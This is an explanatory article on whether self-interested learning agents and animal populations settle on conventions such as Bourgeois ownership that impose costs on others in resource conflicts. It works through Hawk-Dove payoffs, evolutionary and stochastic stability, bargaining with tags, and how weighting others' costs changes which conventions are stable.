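# Do self-interested learning agents converge to conventions that impose costs on others in conflicts over shared resources?

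## What is a convention for settling a conflict over a resource?

In game theory, a convention is a shared rule of behaviour that each party does best to follow as long as the others do, such as keeping to one side of the road. Some conventions settle conflicts over a resource that two or more parties want and cannot all have in full, such as food, a right of way or computing time. Biologists began to model these conflicts in the 1970s to understand how animals fight and when they give way. Economists and philosophers later applied the same models to bargaining and property, and computer scientists apply them to programs that learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. A convention can prevent a fight, but someone still goes without the resource. A separate question is whether self-interested agents will arrive at such a rule, and who will then go without.

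Suppose two cars meet on a stretch of road wide enough for one. *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games* (Sugawara, 2011) models this encounter as a game. A game consists of players, the actions each player can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Here the players are the two cars, and each can proceed or stay. If both proceed, they block each other and have to back out, and each gets −5. If only one proceeds, it gets 3 and the other gets −0.5. If both stay, nothing happens and each gets 0.

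A car does best to stay if the other proceeds, because −0.5 is better than −5, and to proceed if the other stays. So when one proceeds and the other stays, neither can gain by changing its action alone, which makes the combination a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is strict because either car would do worse by changing alone.

The difficulty is that the road has two of these equilibria, depending on which car goes first. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) analyses a longer version on a grid, where each vehicle loses 100 points in a collision, gains 30 for arriving and loses 1 for every step on the way. In one equilibrium, vehicle A drives straight on and vehicle B pulls into the margin in time to let it past. In the other, the vehicles swap roles. Nothing in the game favours one equilibrium over the other, and the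 people who played it mostly followed neither.

A convention determines which outcome people settle on when the payoffs alone don't. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) describes a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", or more formally as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has several equilibria. On the narrow road, either "uphill traffic goes first" or "downhill traffic goes first" would work as a convention.

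The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book Young draws on, required more than this. In his definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), everyone conforms to the rule, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Each person also prefers that everyone conform if at least all but one do, and some other rule would have worked instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

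Shapira and Azaria's road fits Lewis's account fairly well. A driver loses a point for each step spent waiting, so one who has pulled into the margin wants the other to drive on. Many conflicts over resources do not fit. One example is the rule that whoever already holds an item fights for it and the other party yields. The party that yields would much rather meet a holder who was willing to share, so it does not prefer that everybody conform, and the rule is not a convention in Lewis's sense. The economist Robert Sugden counts it as one because neither party can gain by breaking it. His broader definition suits conflicts over resources better, because the loser seldom likes the rule.

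Common knowledge is also a demanding requirement for an animal or a simple program, and it is unnecessary even in Lewis's coordination problems. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a group can learn to play a coordination game without it if each player chooses the best reply to an incomplete record of others' past actions.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The standard model of a two-party conflict is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. Two individuals want a resource of value V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or the other backs down, and a Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or to lose the fight and pay C, so on average each gets (V − C)/2. Two Doves share. With V = 4 and C = 6, the payoffs to the player choosing the row are these:

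| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 4 |
| **Play Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

The game is only interesting when C is larger than V. Otherwise a player never does worse by fighting.

Peaceful sharing is not an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to play Dove can play Hawk and take 4 instead of 2. As on the narrow road, the only equilibria in "pure" strategies, where each player sticks to a single action, are the two in which one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) states that the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, but that is true only if both players must use the same strategy, as in a population whose members cannot tell themselves apart.

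Under that restriction there is one equilibrium left, and it involves chance. Say the other player plays Hawk with probability p. Then:

- Hawk earns −1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 5p.
- Dove earns 0 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 2p.

Hawk and Dove have equal average payoffs when p = V/C = 2/3, and each then earns 2/3. Dove earns more if Hawks are more common than that, and Hawk earns more if they are rarer.

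Players who always shared would each earn 2. The missing 4/3 is lost to fighting, and no other player gains it. Both players choose Hawk in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of meetings, and each of those fights reduces a player's payoff by 3 on average (half of C), so the average loss per meeting is 4/9 × 3 = 4/3.

### Role cues, and who bears the loss

Suppose the players can see some difference between them, such as who arrived first. Such a difference is a role cue if a convention can depend on it. In one convention, the first to arrive plays Hawk and the later arrival plays Dove. Biologists call this the Bourgeois convention when the first arrival counts as the owner. The later arrival gets 0 but would get −1 by fighting, and the first arrival gets 4 but would get only 2 by offering to share, so neither has a reason to deviate. They never fight, and a player who arrives first half the time gets 2 on average,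 three times the average payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

Game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann. The players base their actions on a signal they both observe, such as a traffic light, and each does best by following it if the other does too. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) defines a convention for Hawk-Dove games as a correlated equilibrium that avoids conflict between aggressive strategies.

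The cue can be unrelated to the resource. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, recall Lewis's example of his home town, Oberlin, Ohio, where all local phone calls were cut off after three minutes. The residents adopted the rule that the original caller calls back. Lewis remarked that the person called could have called back instead, or the older of the two. The biologist Ilan Eshel made the same point about Hawk-Dove conflicts, saying that giving way to whoever has the longer thumb would prevent fights just as well as respecting ownership does.

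So a role cue can remove the fighting entirely, but one party still bears a loss. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, use the example of buyers and sellers haggling over a house. If one side always insists on its price and the other always concedes, no sale falls through, but one side of the market takes most of the gain. A cost-imposing convention lets one party take the resource while another bears a loss through delay, exclusion or a smaller share. Sugawara was looking for rules of this type on the narrow road, where some cars take a penalty and traffic as a whole moves faster.

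The size of the later arrival's loss depends on the comparison. The later arrival gets 0, which is 2 less than an equal share and 2/3 less than its payoff in the mixed equilibrium, but 1 more than it would get by fighting an opponent who is sure to fight back. The last difference keeps the convention in place, while the first two matter for judging whether the convention treats the later arrival badly.

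It also matters whether the same party always loses. If the cue is order of arrival and each party comes first half the time, each earns 2 on average. If the cue is body size, the smaller of two neighbours gets 0 every time they meet. The smaller one would do better in the mixed equilibrium, despite the fighting, but it cannot get there by itself, because its payoff falls to −1 if it starts to fight while its neighbour keeps fighting. In general, a party that holds the favoured role in a fraction q of meetings earns 4q on average, which is more than the mixed equilibrium's 2/3 when q is above 1/6. Even a quite unequal convention can therefore leave both sides better off than the mixed equilibrium.

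Alternation can also emerge without an outside cue. *How individuals learn to take turns* describes simulated learners who repeatedly choose between a freeway and a side road. They learn to swap routes each round, but only when the payoffs make taking turns the best outcome for the pair.

### Evolutionary stability and the replicator equation

A Nash equilibrium rules out gains from deviating but allows ties, and a newcomer that merely ties may spread by drift. For populations, Maynard Smith and Price introduced a stronger requirement, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). This is a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative that enters the population. Write π(S | T) for the payoff to strategy S against strategy T. Then S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T:

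1. π(S | S) ≥ π(T | S), so that T does no better than S against the common strategy; and
2. if these two payoffs are equal, π(S | T) > π(T | T), so that S does better against T than T does against itself.

The mixed strategy of the Hawk-Dove game shows why the definition needs its second clause. Let S play Hawk with probability 2/3, and let T play Hawk with some other probability q. Every strategy earns 2/3 against S, so T does as well as S there. But S earns 10/3 − 4q against T, while T earns 2 − 3q² against itself. The difference is 3(q − 2/3)², which is positive for every q other than 2/3. The mixed strategy is therefore an ESS as long as the players cannot see any role cue.

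The ESS definition leaves out how a population changes over time. The usual model of that is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff at the moment, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. In words, a strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average, and shrinks if its payoff is below average. (Some versions divide the right-hand side by f̄, which alters the speed of change and not its direction as long as f̄ is positive.)

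For Hawk and Dove with V = 4 and C = 6, let x be the share of Hawks. The equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x). The share of Hawks rises when it is below 2/3 and falls when it is above, so any population that starts with some of each moves towards two-thirds Hawks. The payoffs may stand for offspring, but the same equation can also describe people copying whoever does well.

### Learning from one's own rewards

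A reinforcement learner changes its behaviour within its own lifetime. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. Herrmann and Skyrms describe a very simple version with an urn of coloured balls, one colour per action. The learner draws a ball, takes the matching action, puts the ball back and adds more of the same colour in proportion to the reward.

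The Hawk-Dove game has a payoff of −1, but a player can't add a negative number of balls. To run the game this way, one can add 1 to every payoff without changing the equilibria. A Hawk then adds five Hawk balls after meeting a Dove and none after meeting another Hawk. A Dove adds three Dove balls after sharing and one after retreating.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several such learners in one environment. Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe its aim as finding optimal decision policies for two or more interacting artificial agents. The simplest design uses independent learners, each of which adjusts its behaviour from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. If an opponent becomes more aggressive, such a learner treats this as a change in the environment that lowers the reward for playing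 Hawk.

A self-interested reward is a training signal made up only of the agent's own gains and losses. In the Hawk-Dove table, it is the agent's own payoff. A Hawk that takes everything from a Dove learns only from the 4 it received, not from the Dove's 0. The Dove's loss can affect the Hawk only if it leads the other agent to behave differently later.

Self-interest in this sense depends on the reward, not the learning method. Sugawara gave some simulated cars a payoff of 3 for letting the other car through. Those cars still learn from their own payoffs, but they now benefit from the other car's progress.

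Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, studied agents that choose strategies by the total reward each has brought them, and proved that for a class of games the whole group eventually settles on one convention. They simulated a game that rewards agents for doing the same thing. Settling on a convention is harder when agents contest a resource, because one has to take it while the other gives way. Learners can do this only if they perceive a cue that distinguishes their roles, or if the same two meet so often that one regularly takes the resource (Hawk) and the other regularly gives way (Dove), in which case the same party loses every time.

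### Two meanings of "discounting"

An agent can discount a cost because it falls on someone else or because it comes later. Models of conflict include both kinds of discounting, which are easy to confuse.

The weight on others' costs, w, is how much an agent or a rule counts another player's loss relative to the agent's own. The loss does not count at w = 0 and counts in full at w = 1. A player who takes the whole resource from a Dove instead of sharing it gains 2, and the Dove loses 2, so the move is worth 2 − 2w to the player. That is 2 for a purely self-interested player (w = 0), 1 at w = 0.5, and 0 at w = 1.

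The time discount factor, δ, is the weight given to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A payoff n rounds ahead is multiplied by δⁿ, so with δ = 0.9, a payoff of 4 in the next round is worth 3.6 now. Reinforcement-learning papers usually write γ for the same quantity.

Shapira and Azaria's driving agent maximises β times its own outcome plus (1 − β) times the human driver's. This gives the human's outcome a weight of w = (1 − β)/β relative to the agent's own, so β = 0.8 would mean w = 0.25. The agent's time discount factor is 0.999, so its total return is almost a plain sum of the rewards. Shapira and Azaria stress that the agent is still selfish. It counts the human's outcome because their model of human drivers is unreliable, and they expected the agent to score better for itself if it assumed that people look after their own interests. A positive w therefore does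 not prove that an agent's designers wanted it to spare others.

The two quantities vary independently, so an agent can be very patient and care nothing for anyone else. But δ affects who bears the costs of a convention, even one that looks fair. If two parties take turns using a resource worth 4 each time, the second party's total discounted value is δ times the first's. With δ = 0.9 and no final round, the first receives about 21.1 and the second about 18.9.

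## Which conventions are evolutionarily stable?

We can test whether a convention is evolutionarily stable by comparing the payoffs of a population that follows it with those of a few individuals who do something else. In a population that follows the Bourgeois convention, with V = 4 and C = 6 as before, each individual earns 2 on average if it is the owner in half of its meetings.

A Hawk that enters this population fights in both roles. Half of its opponents are intruders, who yield and leave it 4. The other half are owners, who fight back, so it averages −1 against them and 1.5 overall. A Dove gets 2 from sharing with intruders and 0 from retreating before owners, for an average of 1. An anti-Bourgeois newcomer earns the least, 0.5, because it fights owners, who fight back, and shares with intruders, who would have yielded everything.

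The payoffs to the strategy in each row are these:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois | Against anti-Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Anti-Bourgeois** | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

Bourgeois earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it, so it is evolutionarily stable. Anti-Bourgeois is also stable, with the same payoffs, because nothing in the game depends on which party we call the owner.

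Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, showed that letting the first finder keep a resource and letting the latecomer take it are both evolutionarily stable rules whenever the harm from a fight exceeds the resource's value. They assumed a difference between the parties, such as who arrived first, that affects neither that value nor the chance of winning a fight. They doubted that any real difference is that neutral, but a neutral one is enough to settle a contest. A biologist who sees animals give way without a fight therefore need not suppose that the winner was stronger or had more to gain.

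The mixed strategy, which fights two-thirds of the time regardless of role, stops being an ESS once the players can see a role cue. Every strategy, including Bourgeois, earns 2/3 against it. But Bourgeois earns 2 against itself, while the mixed strategy earns only 4/3 against Bourgeois, so Bourgeois players spread. De Beule (2012), in *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game*, plotted the replicator equation for Hawks, Doves and Bourgeois players at the same ratio of value to cost, and the all-Bourgeois population was the only stable state.

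If the population contains only Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois players, the more common convention takes over. When a share b of the players are Bourgeois, Bourgeois earns 0.5 + 1.5b and anti-Bourgeois earns 2 − 1.5b. These payoffs are equal at b = 1/2, and Bourgeois earns more above that share and less below it.

### Selten's theorem

Selten (1988, first published in 1980) proved in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* that if two opponents always have different roles, an ESS must be a pure strategy and a strict equilibrium.

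Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in a set of lecture notes. Write a strategy as (x, y), meaning "play x as owner and y as intruder", and let π₁ and π₂ be the payoffs to the owner and the intruder. Suppose that (x, y) is an ESS, but that an intruder could do equally well with some other action y″. A mutant that plays (x, y″) then ties with the rest of the population, so the second clause of the ESS definition has to exclude it:

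π₁(x, y″) + π₂(x, y) > π₁(x, y″) + π₂(x, y″)

The left side is the common strategy's payoff against the mutant, and the right side is the mutant's payoff against itself. The owner's payoff cancels, which leaves π₂(x, y) > π₂(x, y″). This contradicts the assumption that the two actions tie. A player should randomise between two actions only if both give the same payoff, so every mixed strategy involves such a tie and cannot be an ESS.

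Without roles, Hawks become less successful as they spread, because they meet each other more often. With roles, an intruder never meets another intruder, so fights between intruders can't limit their aggression. If intruders become a little more aggressive, owners do better by yielding. Once owners yield, intruders do better by always fighting, and the population ends up at anti-Bourgeois. If owners happen to become more aggressive first, it ends up at Bourgeois. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that in Selten's model the behaviours produced by ESSs are exactly the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria. Any fixed difference between the parties can serve as the coordinating signal.

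The theorem assumes that opponents always have different roles and know it. Maynard Smith and Parker also modelled animals that judge whether an opponent is larger, equal or smaller, and are wrong a third of the time. When the larger animal always wins, fighting opponents that look smaller and yielding to those that look larger is stable for any C/V between about 0.2 and 18. For some of these values, animals that see no difference still randomise between fighting and yielding. At C/V = 1.5, they fight about 47% of the time, according to Maynard Smith and Parker's formula.

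### Why do animals respect ownership more often than its reverse?

In nature, the Bourgeois convention is much more common than anti-Bourgeois. Maynard Smith and Parker describe contests in which a male dung fly attacks a rival already mounted on a female, and the mounted male usually wins within seconds. De Beule cites speckled wood butterflies in England, where the resident wins territorial disputes, though the same species reportedly behaves differently elsewhere. Clear cases of anti-Bourgeois are rare, and the usual example is *Oecobius civitas*, a Mexican spider. A spider disturbed in its hiding place runs into another spider's hiding place, and the occupant leaves to find a new one instead of fighting.

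Maynard Smith and Parker suggested that owners usually have slightly more to gain, because an owner knows where the food and shelter are and would have to start again elsewhere if it lost. The Bourgeois rule does not depend on whether the owner would lose more than the intruder would gain, but such a difference can affect which rule spreads.

Suppose the resource is worth 5 to the owner and 3 to the intruder, with C still at 6. In a population that ignores roles and fights two-thirds of the time, the average payoff is 2/3. A rare Bourgeois player averages 11/12 and a rare anti-Bourgeois player 5/12, so only Bourgeois can spread. But anti-Bourgeois is still stable once established, because an owner who resists gets (5 − 6)/2 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from leaving. Resisting would be better only if the resource were worth more than 6 to the owner. Unequal values make anti-Bourgeois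 easier to overturn, since Bourgeois players now take over once they make up more than a third of the population instead of half. Unequal values can therefore explain why Bourgeois emerges in a population without a convention, but they are a much weaker explanation for how it would replace anti-Bourgeois.

Maynard Smith and Parker found the same pattern in the "war of attrition", a contest in which two rivals display until one gives up, and both lose more the longer it lasts. Without roles, the ESS is to choose a random waiting time that would mean losing V on average, and the losses from waiting cancel out the winner's gain. With roles, one party leaves at once because the other is prepared to wait too long. The party that stays must be ready to lose more than the resource is worth to the one that leaves. In the example just given, that means more than 3 for a Bourgeois owner and more than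 5 for an anti-Bourgeois intruder.

Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, call this readiness the reserve strategy. Either role rule is an ESS only if the reserve strategy is damaging enough. Once a population has settled on a rule, individuals normally don't have to use the reserve strategy, so selection may do little to maintain it. This could undermine anti-Bourgeois more, because that rule needs the larger threat. That is a conjecture about why anti-Bourgeois is rare, and it doesn't prove that the rule must disappear.

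Owners may also be more likely to win fights. If the owner wins with probability x, Maynard Smith and Parker's analysis of unequal strength implies that anti-Bourgeois is stable only when C/V exceeds x/(1 − x). With V = 4 and C = 6, the limit is x = 0.6. An owner that wins 70% of its fights expects 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 from resisting, so it will not yield. If the cost of losing, C, rises to 12, the limit rises to 0.75 and the same owner should yield. A higher cost of losing therefore helps stabilise whichever convention is already established, including one that works against owners.

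Bourgeois has a further advantage, but only when more than two parties want the same thing. There is one owner but there may be several intruders, so under a rule where intruders fight, they end up fighting each other. This seems a good reason for people to respect possession of a house or a parking space.

### Contests that repeat

Under anti-Bourgeois, whoever takes a territory becomes its owner and has to give it up to the next intruder. This rapid turnover is a common objection to the convention, but it doesn't make the convention unstable, because a single owner who refuses to leave still has to fight. The turnover is wasteful if moving takes effort or a territory takes time to explore. If moving takes no effort, the population as a whole holds just as much territory as it would under Bourgeois, and the losses are spread more evenly.

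Repetition can also undermine Bourgeois if intruders have little chance of finding a free territory elsewhere. Suppose a territory yields 4 in every round, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and other members of the population will respect whoever holds it. Permanent possession is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. An intruder with no chance of finding a free territory gets 0 by yielding and (40 − 6)/2 = 17 by fighting once for this one, so it should fight. Biologists call this the desperado effect. If the intruder is sure to find a free territory in the next round, yielding is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, so it should yield, as Bourgeois prescribes.

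When the same two animals meet repeatedly, they may not need ownership to settle conflicts. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) simulates repeated contests without owners, in which one animal may be more likely to win a fight. Each animal chooses its move based on the result of the previous round and sometimes on what it knows about their relative strength. Sharing was stable only when fighting did little harm and the animals were of similar strength. In most other situations the stable outcome was dominance, in which one animal takes the resource and the other submits. When the animals did not know their relative strength, the most successful strategies were to fight for a limited period to find out, then stop.

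Repetition is a weaker explanation for ownership conventions because opponents who meet again can use the result of an earlier fight, rather than ownership, to decide who yields. Deciding this way also changes who loses, since a subordinate loses to the same opponent every time.

### Which cue does a population adopt?

Eshel's thumb-length rule raises a harder problem than the choice between Bourgeois and its reverse, because a population could base its convention on any of endless differences between individuals. Herrmann and Skyrms let their simulated populations invent cues. Each individual receives a random value for each of countless traits, and a new mutant may follow a rule such as "fight if my value for this trait is larger than yours". Mixtures of rules that use different traits can be equilibria, but only a population in which everyone uses the same rule is evolutionarily stable.

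The simulations started with one Hawk and one Dove. A single convention made up more than three-quarters of the population in 5.6% of runs after 100 rounds and in 26.2% after 600 rounds. Computing limits stopped the simulations there, so the share of runs that would eventually have settled is unknown. The rule invented first had an advantage, but 40.6% of the conventions that took over were invented later. If the order of invention represents how noticeable each trait is, the convention based on the most noticeable trait often loses. Which convention takes over therefore depends partly on history, as Eshel argued.

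In this model, a convention can raise the average payoff and still leave some individuals worse off, because each individual keeps its trait values for life. Herrmann and Skyrms use payoffs of 3 for taking the resource, 2 for sharing it, 1 for yielding and 0 for fighting another Hawk. If everyone follows the "larger value fights" rule, someone whose value exceeds that of a fraction t of the population earns 1 + 2t. The population average is 2, compared with 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium of Hawks and Doves. But anyone in the lowest quarter earns less than 1.5 and, like the smaller neighbour under a body-size rule, would do better without the convention.

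Conventions can be learned as well as inherited. De Beule points out that genes could hardly encode the meaning of a "private property" sign, so newcomers have to learn it. His simulated agents keep a score for fighting and for yielding in each role, and update these scores using the payoffs they receive. In a fixed population, experienced agents sometimes settled on different rules. When new agents kept replacing old ones and the learning parameters were favourable, the population reached a shared convention, which could be either Bourgeois or anti-Bourgeois.

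### Norms as correlated equilibria

Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay proposed in 2019 that social norms evolve as correlated equilibria. They treated a norm as two beliefs about a signal, one prescribing how to respond to it and the other describing how the other party will respond. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restates the theory in reinforcement learning notation.

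A norm is rational if its prescription is a best reply to the behaviour it describes. "Always fight, because others always yield" is rational in this sense, but if everyone adopts it, the description is false. A norm is consistent if its prescription is a best reply when the other party follows the same norm. Morsky and Akçay proved that every evolutionarily stable norm is consistent. Consistency partly preserves Lewis's requirement that people have correct expectations about each other, without requiring common knowledge.

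Puelma Touzel places the theory in a Markov game, where the environment's state changes over time and each agent sees only part of it. Correlations between what the agents see can then serve as the signal. In the version worked out in detail, the agents' actions do not affect the next state and the rewards do not depend on the state, so it does not yet cover a pasture that grazing can exhaust or an owner who improves a territory.

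The theory also allows signals that sometimes tell both parties to yield, in which case they share the resource. Suppose this happens with probability b, and the signal otherwise picks one party at random to take everything. A party told to yield knows the other may have been told the same, which makes fighting more tempting. With V = 4 and C = 6, following the signal remains an equilibrium as long as b is at most 1/5. Each party still averages 2, but at b = 1/5 both get a share in a fifth of meetings.

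In some conflicts, sharing also raises the total payoff. Puelma Touzel's standard example is a game with payoffs of 3.5 for taking the resource, 3 for sharing, 1 for yielding and 0 for a collision. If one party always takes the resource and the other yields, the average payoff is 2.25, below the 2.33 of the mixed equilibrium with no signal. A signal that lets both parties share almost half the time raises the average to about 2.6. A convention that imposes costs on others can therefore be stable even when it gives a lower average payoff than having no convention.

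Puelma Touzel also ran the replicator equation on such norms. When joint advice to yield was common, nearly every starting population ended up following the signal. When it was rare, a sizable share ended up doing the opposite, much as a population can end up at anti-Bourgeois. The paper's test counts ties as stable, so it also classes the mixed equilibrium as stable, which seems to contradict Selten. But changing the population by one part in a thousand was enough to dislodge that equilibrium.

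### Resources that the parties can divide

So far one party has usually taken the whole resource. In the Nash demand game, two parties each name the share they want. Bagnoli and Negroni (2013), in *Egalitarianism*, use it for the division of a jointly produced surplus. Each party gets what it asked for if the demands add up to no more than the whole, and both get nothing otherwise. With three possible demands, the payoffs to the player in the row are:

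| | Other asks for 1/3 | Other asks for 1/2 | Other asks for 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for 1/3** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Ask for 1/2** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Ask for 2/3** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The equal split is evolutionarily stable because, if everyone else asks for half, a player who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gets less than half.

A population in which half the members ask for 1/3 of the resource and half ask for 2/3 is also stable. The modest members, who ask for 1/3, always get it. The greedy members, who ask for 2/3, get it when they meet a modest member, which is half the time, and get nothing otherwise, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who asks for 1/2 gets it only when meeting a modest member and averages 1/4. If greedy members become more common, they meet each other more often and earn less than modest members, so the population returns to an even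 mix.

That mix wastes a third of the resource. In a quarter of meetings, both players are greedy and lose all of it. In another quarter, both are modest and leave a third of it unclaimed. The total loss is 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/3, and everyone earns 1/3 on average, where an equal split would give them 1/2. A single player can't do better by asking for half. If the rest remain evenly divided between greedy and modest, players who ask for half earn the most only once they are more than a third of the population.

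A role cue removes the waste: if owners ask for 2/3 and intruders for 1/3, their demands always add up to the whole resource, and players who are owners half the time average 1/2. The same is true of 60–40, 90–10 or any other division in which both sides get something. Each is a strict equilibrium, so we can't use evolutionary stability to predict which division will arise.

### Stochastic stability

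Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced a finer test in 1990, which assumes that people occasionally make mistakes or experiment. Given enough time, these errors will move a population from any convention to another, but some conventions take more errors to dislodge. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the probability of an error goes to zero.

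Young applied this test to the Nash demand game in 1993. His players learn from samples of past play, as in his work on coordination games, but come from two groups. He proved that if both groups have equally good information and shares can vary in small steps, the stochastically stable division is close to the one that maximises the product of the two groups' gains in utility. If the groups are alike, that division is the equal split.

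An unequal convention is easier to upset than an equal one because the richer side has more to lose from a failed bargain. In a simplified example, demands come in tenths and the convention is 70–30. If some members of the poorer group mistakenly ask for 40, a member of the richer group can keep asking for 70 and risk getting nothing, or settle for 60. Settling is better once more than one in seven of the demands it remembers are for 40. A member of the poorer group drops from 30 to 20 only after more than one in three of the demands it remembers are too high. At 50–50, either side holds out until more than one in five are too high. The result concerns the very long run with very rare errors, however, and a population can stay at an unequal division for a long time before enough errors coincide.

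The equal split also depends on what happens before the bargaining. Bagnoli and Negroni let two parties first decide whether to make an investment that costs one of them more than the other. If only one invests, that party can divide the surplus as it likes under private property, but under communal property the other party has the right to refuse its offer. Under private property the equal split of the surplus always evolves, and the party with the higher costs ends up worse off. Under communal property the higher-cost party may get more than half.

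Suppose joint investment produces 12, a single investment produces 4, and investing costs one party 3 and the other 1. If they split the 12 equally, they net 3 and 5, and the higher-cost party could hope for almost 4 by letting the other invest alone. The division that keeps both investing under communal property gives 7 to the higher-cost party and 5 to the other, so each nets 4. The division that evolves is therefore one the higher-cost party has no reason to abandon, and whether it is equal depends on how much that party could get by letting the other invest alone.

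### Unequal conventions between groups with visible tags

A tag is a visible mark, such as a colour, that has no effect on the payoffs. Two members of the same group see no difference between them, so they can settle on the equal split or on the wasteful mix. When members of different groups meet, the tags act as roles, and Selten's argument that only a strict equilibrium is stable applies. One strict equilibrium is for greens to ask blues for 2/3 and blues to ask greens for 1/3. A blue who asks a green for half instead gets nothing.

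Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young simulated bargaining in 2001 with agents who remembered earlier opponents' demands and usually played the best reply. When the agents had no coloured tags, they either divided equally or stayed for long periods in a mixed state with many failed bargains. When they had tags, one group could come to demand the larger share from the other, even though the colours meant nothing at the start and members of the favoured group shared equally among themselves. Equal division was still the stochastically stable outcome, but reaching it could take an enormous amount of time.

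The smaller the disadvantaged group, the more each of its members loses relative to equal sharing, and the less each member of the other group gains. Suppose people meet at random and share equally within their group, but greens take 2/3 of the resource when they meet blues. If the groups are the same size, greens average 0.58 and blues 0.42, compared with 0.5 if everyone shared equally. If blues are only a tenth of the population, nine in ten of their meetings are with greens, so they average 0.35 while greens average 0.52.

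A small group would gain just as much if the convention favoured it, but the philosopher Justin Bruner found that the small group often loses. Its members meet majority members much more often than majority members meet them, so they adapt sooner. While the majority's demands are still unsettled, the safe response is to ask for little, and the majority then learns that it can ask for more.

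## How does discounting the costs imposed on others change the stable conventions?

The players so far have counted only their own payoffs, so their weight on others' costs, w, has been 0. The weight can be positive either because players care about each other's payoffs, or because they care only about their own but follow a rule that requires them to give way when the other would lose too much. Players who care about each other have their own reason to hold back, but a self-interested player will follow the rule only if breaking it would lower its own payoff.

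The calculations below are worked illustrations unless the text credits them to a published work.

### Players who care about each other's payoffs

Suppose each player values its own payoff plus w times the other's. If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, the player now maximises

U(x, y) = π(x, y) + w π(y, x)

The Hawk-Dove table becomes:

| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
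| **Play Hawk** | (1 + w)(V − C)/2 | V |
| **Play Dove** | wV | (1 + w)V/2 |

A Dove that retreats now gets wV instead of 0, because it values the Hawk's gain. If the players see no role cue and a share p of them play Hawk, the two actions are worth the same when

p(1 + w)(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = pwV + (1 − p)(1 + w)V/2

Solving for p gives

p = (1 − w)V / ((1 + w)C)

If this is more than 1, everyone plays Hawk. With V = 4 and C = 6, the share of Hawks is 2/3 at w = 0, 2/9 at w = 0.5 and 0 at w = 1. The average payoff, counting only what each player itself receives, is 2 − 3p². It rises from 0.67 at w = 0 to 1.85 at w = 0.5, so half weight recovers eight-ninths of the payoff lost to fighting at w = 0.

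*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that self-interested agents trained on a contested resource will settle at a Hawk share of V/C, and that only a change in V/C can shift them. In its example, V = 2 and C = 4, so half the agents play Hawk. But if each agent's reward also included the other's payoff, weighted by w = 0.5, that share would fall to 1/6 with V and C unchanged, and a role cue could end the fighting even at w = 0.

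With a role cue, the Bourgeois convention has to satisfy both parties:

- The owner must prefer taking the resource, worth V, to sharing it, worth (1 + w)V/2. It does whenever w is below 1.
- The intruder must prefer yielding, worth wV, to fighting, worth (1 + w)(V − C)/2. It does when C(1 + w) > V(1 − w).

At w = 0 the second condition is the familiar C > V. A higher w relaxes it, so the convention can settle more conflicts when players care more about others. If a resource is worth 4 and a fight costs 2, self-interested intruders fight, because fighting brings them 1 and yielding brings them 0. If w is above 1/3, intruders yield and the average payoff doubles from 1 to 2. The same condition applies to anti-Bourgeois.

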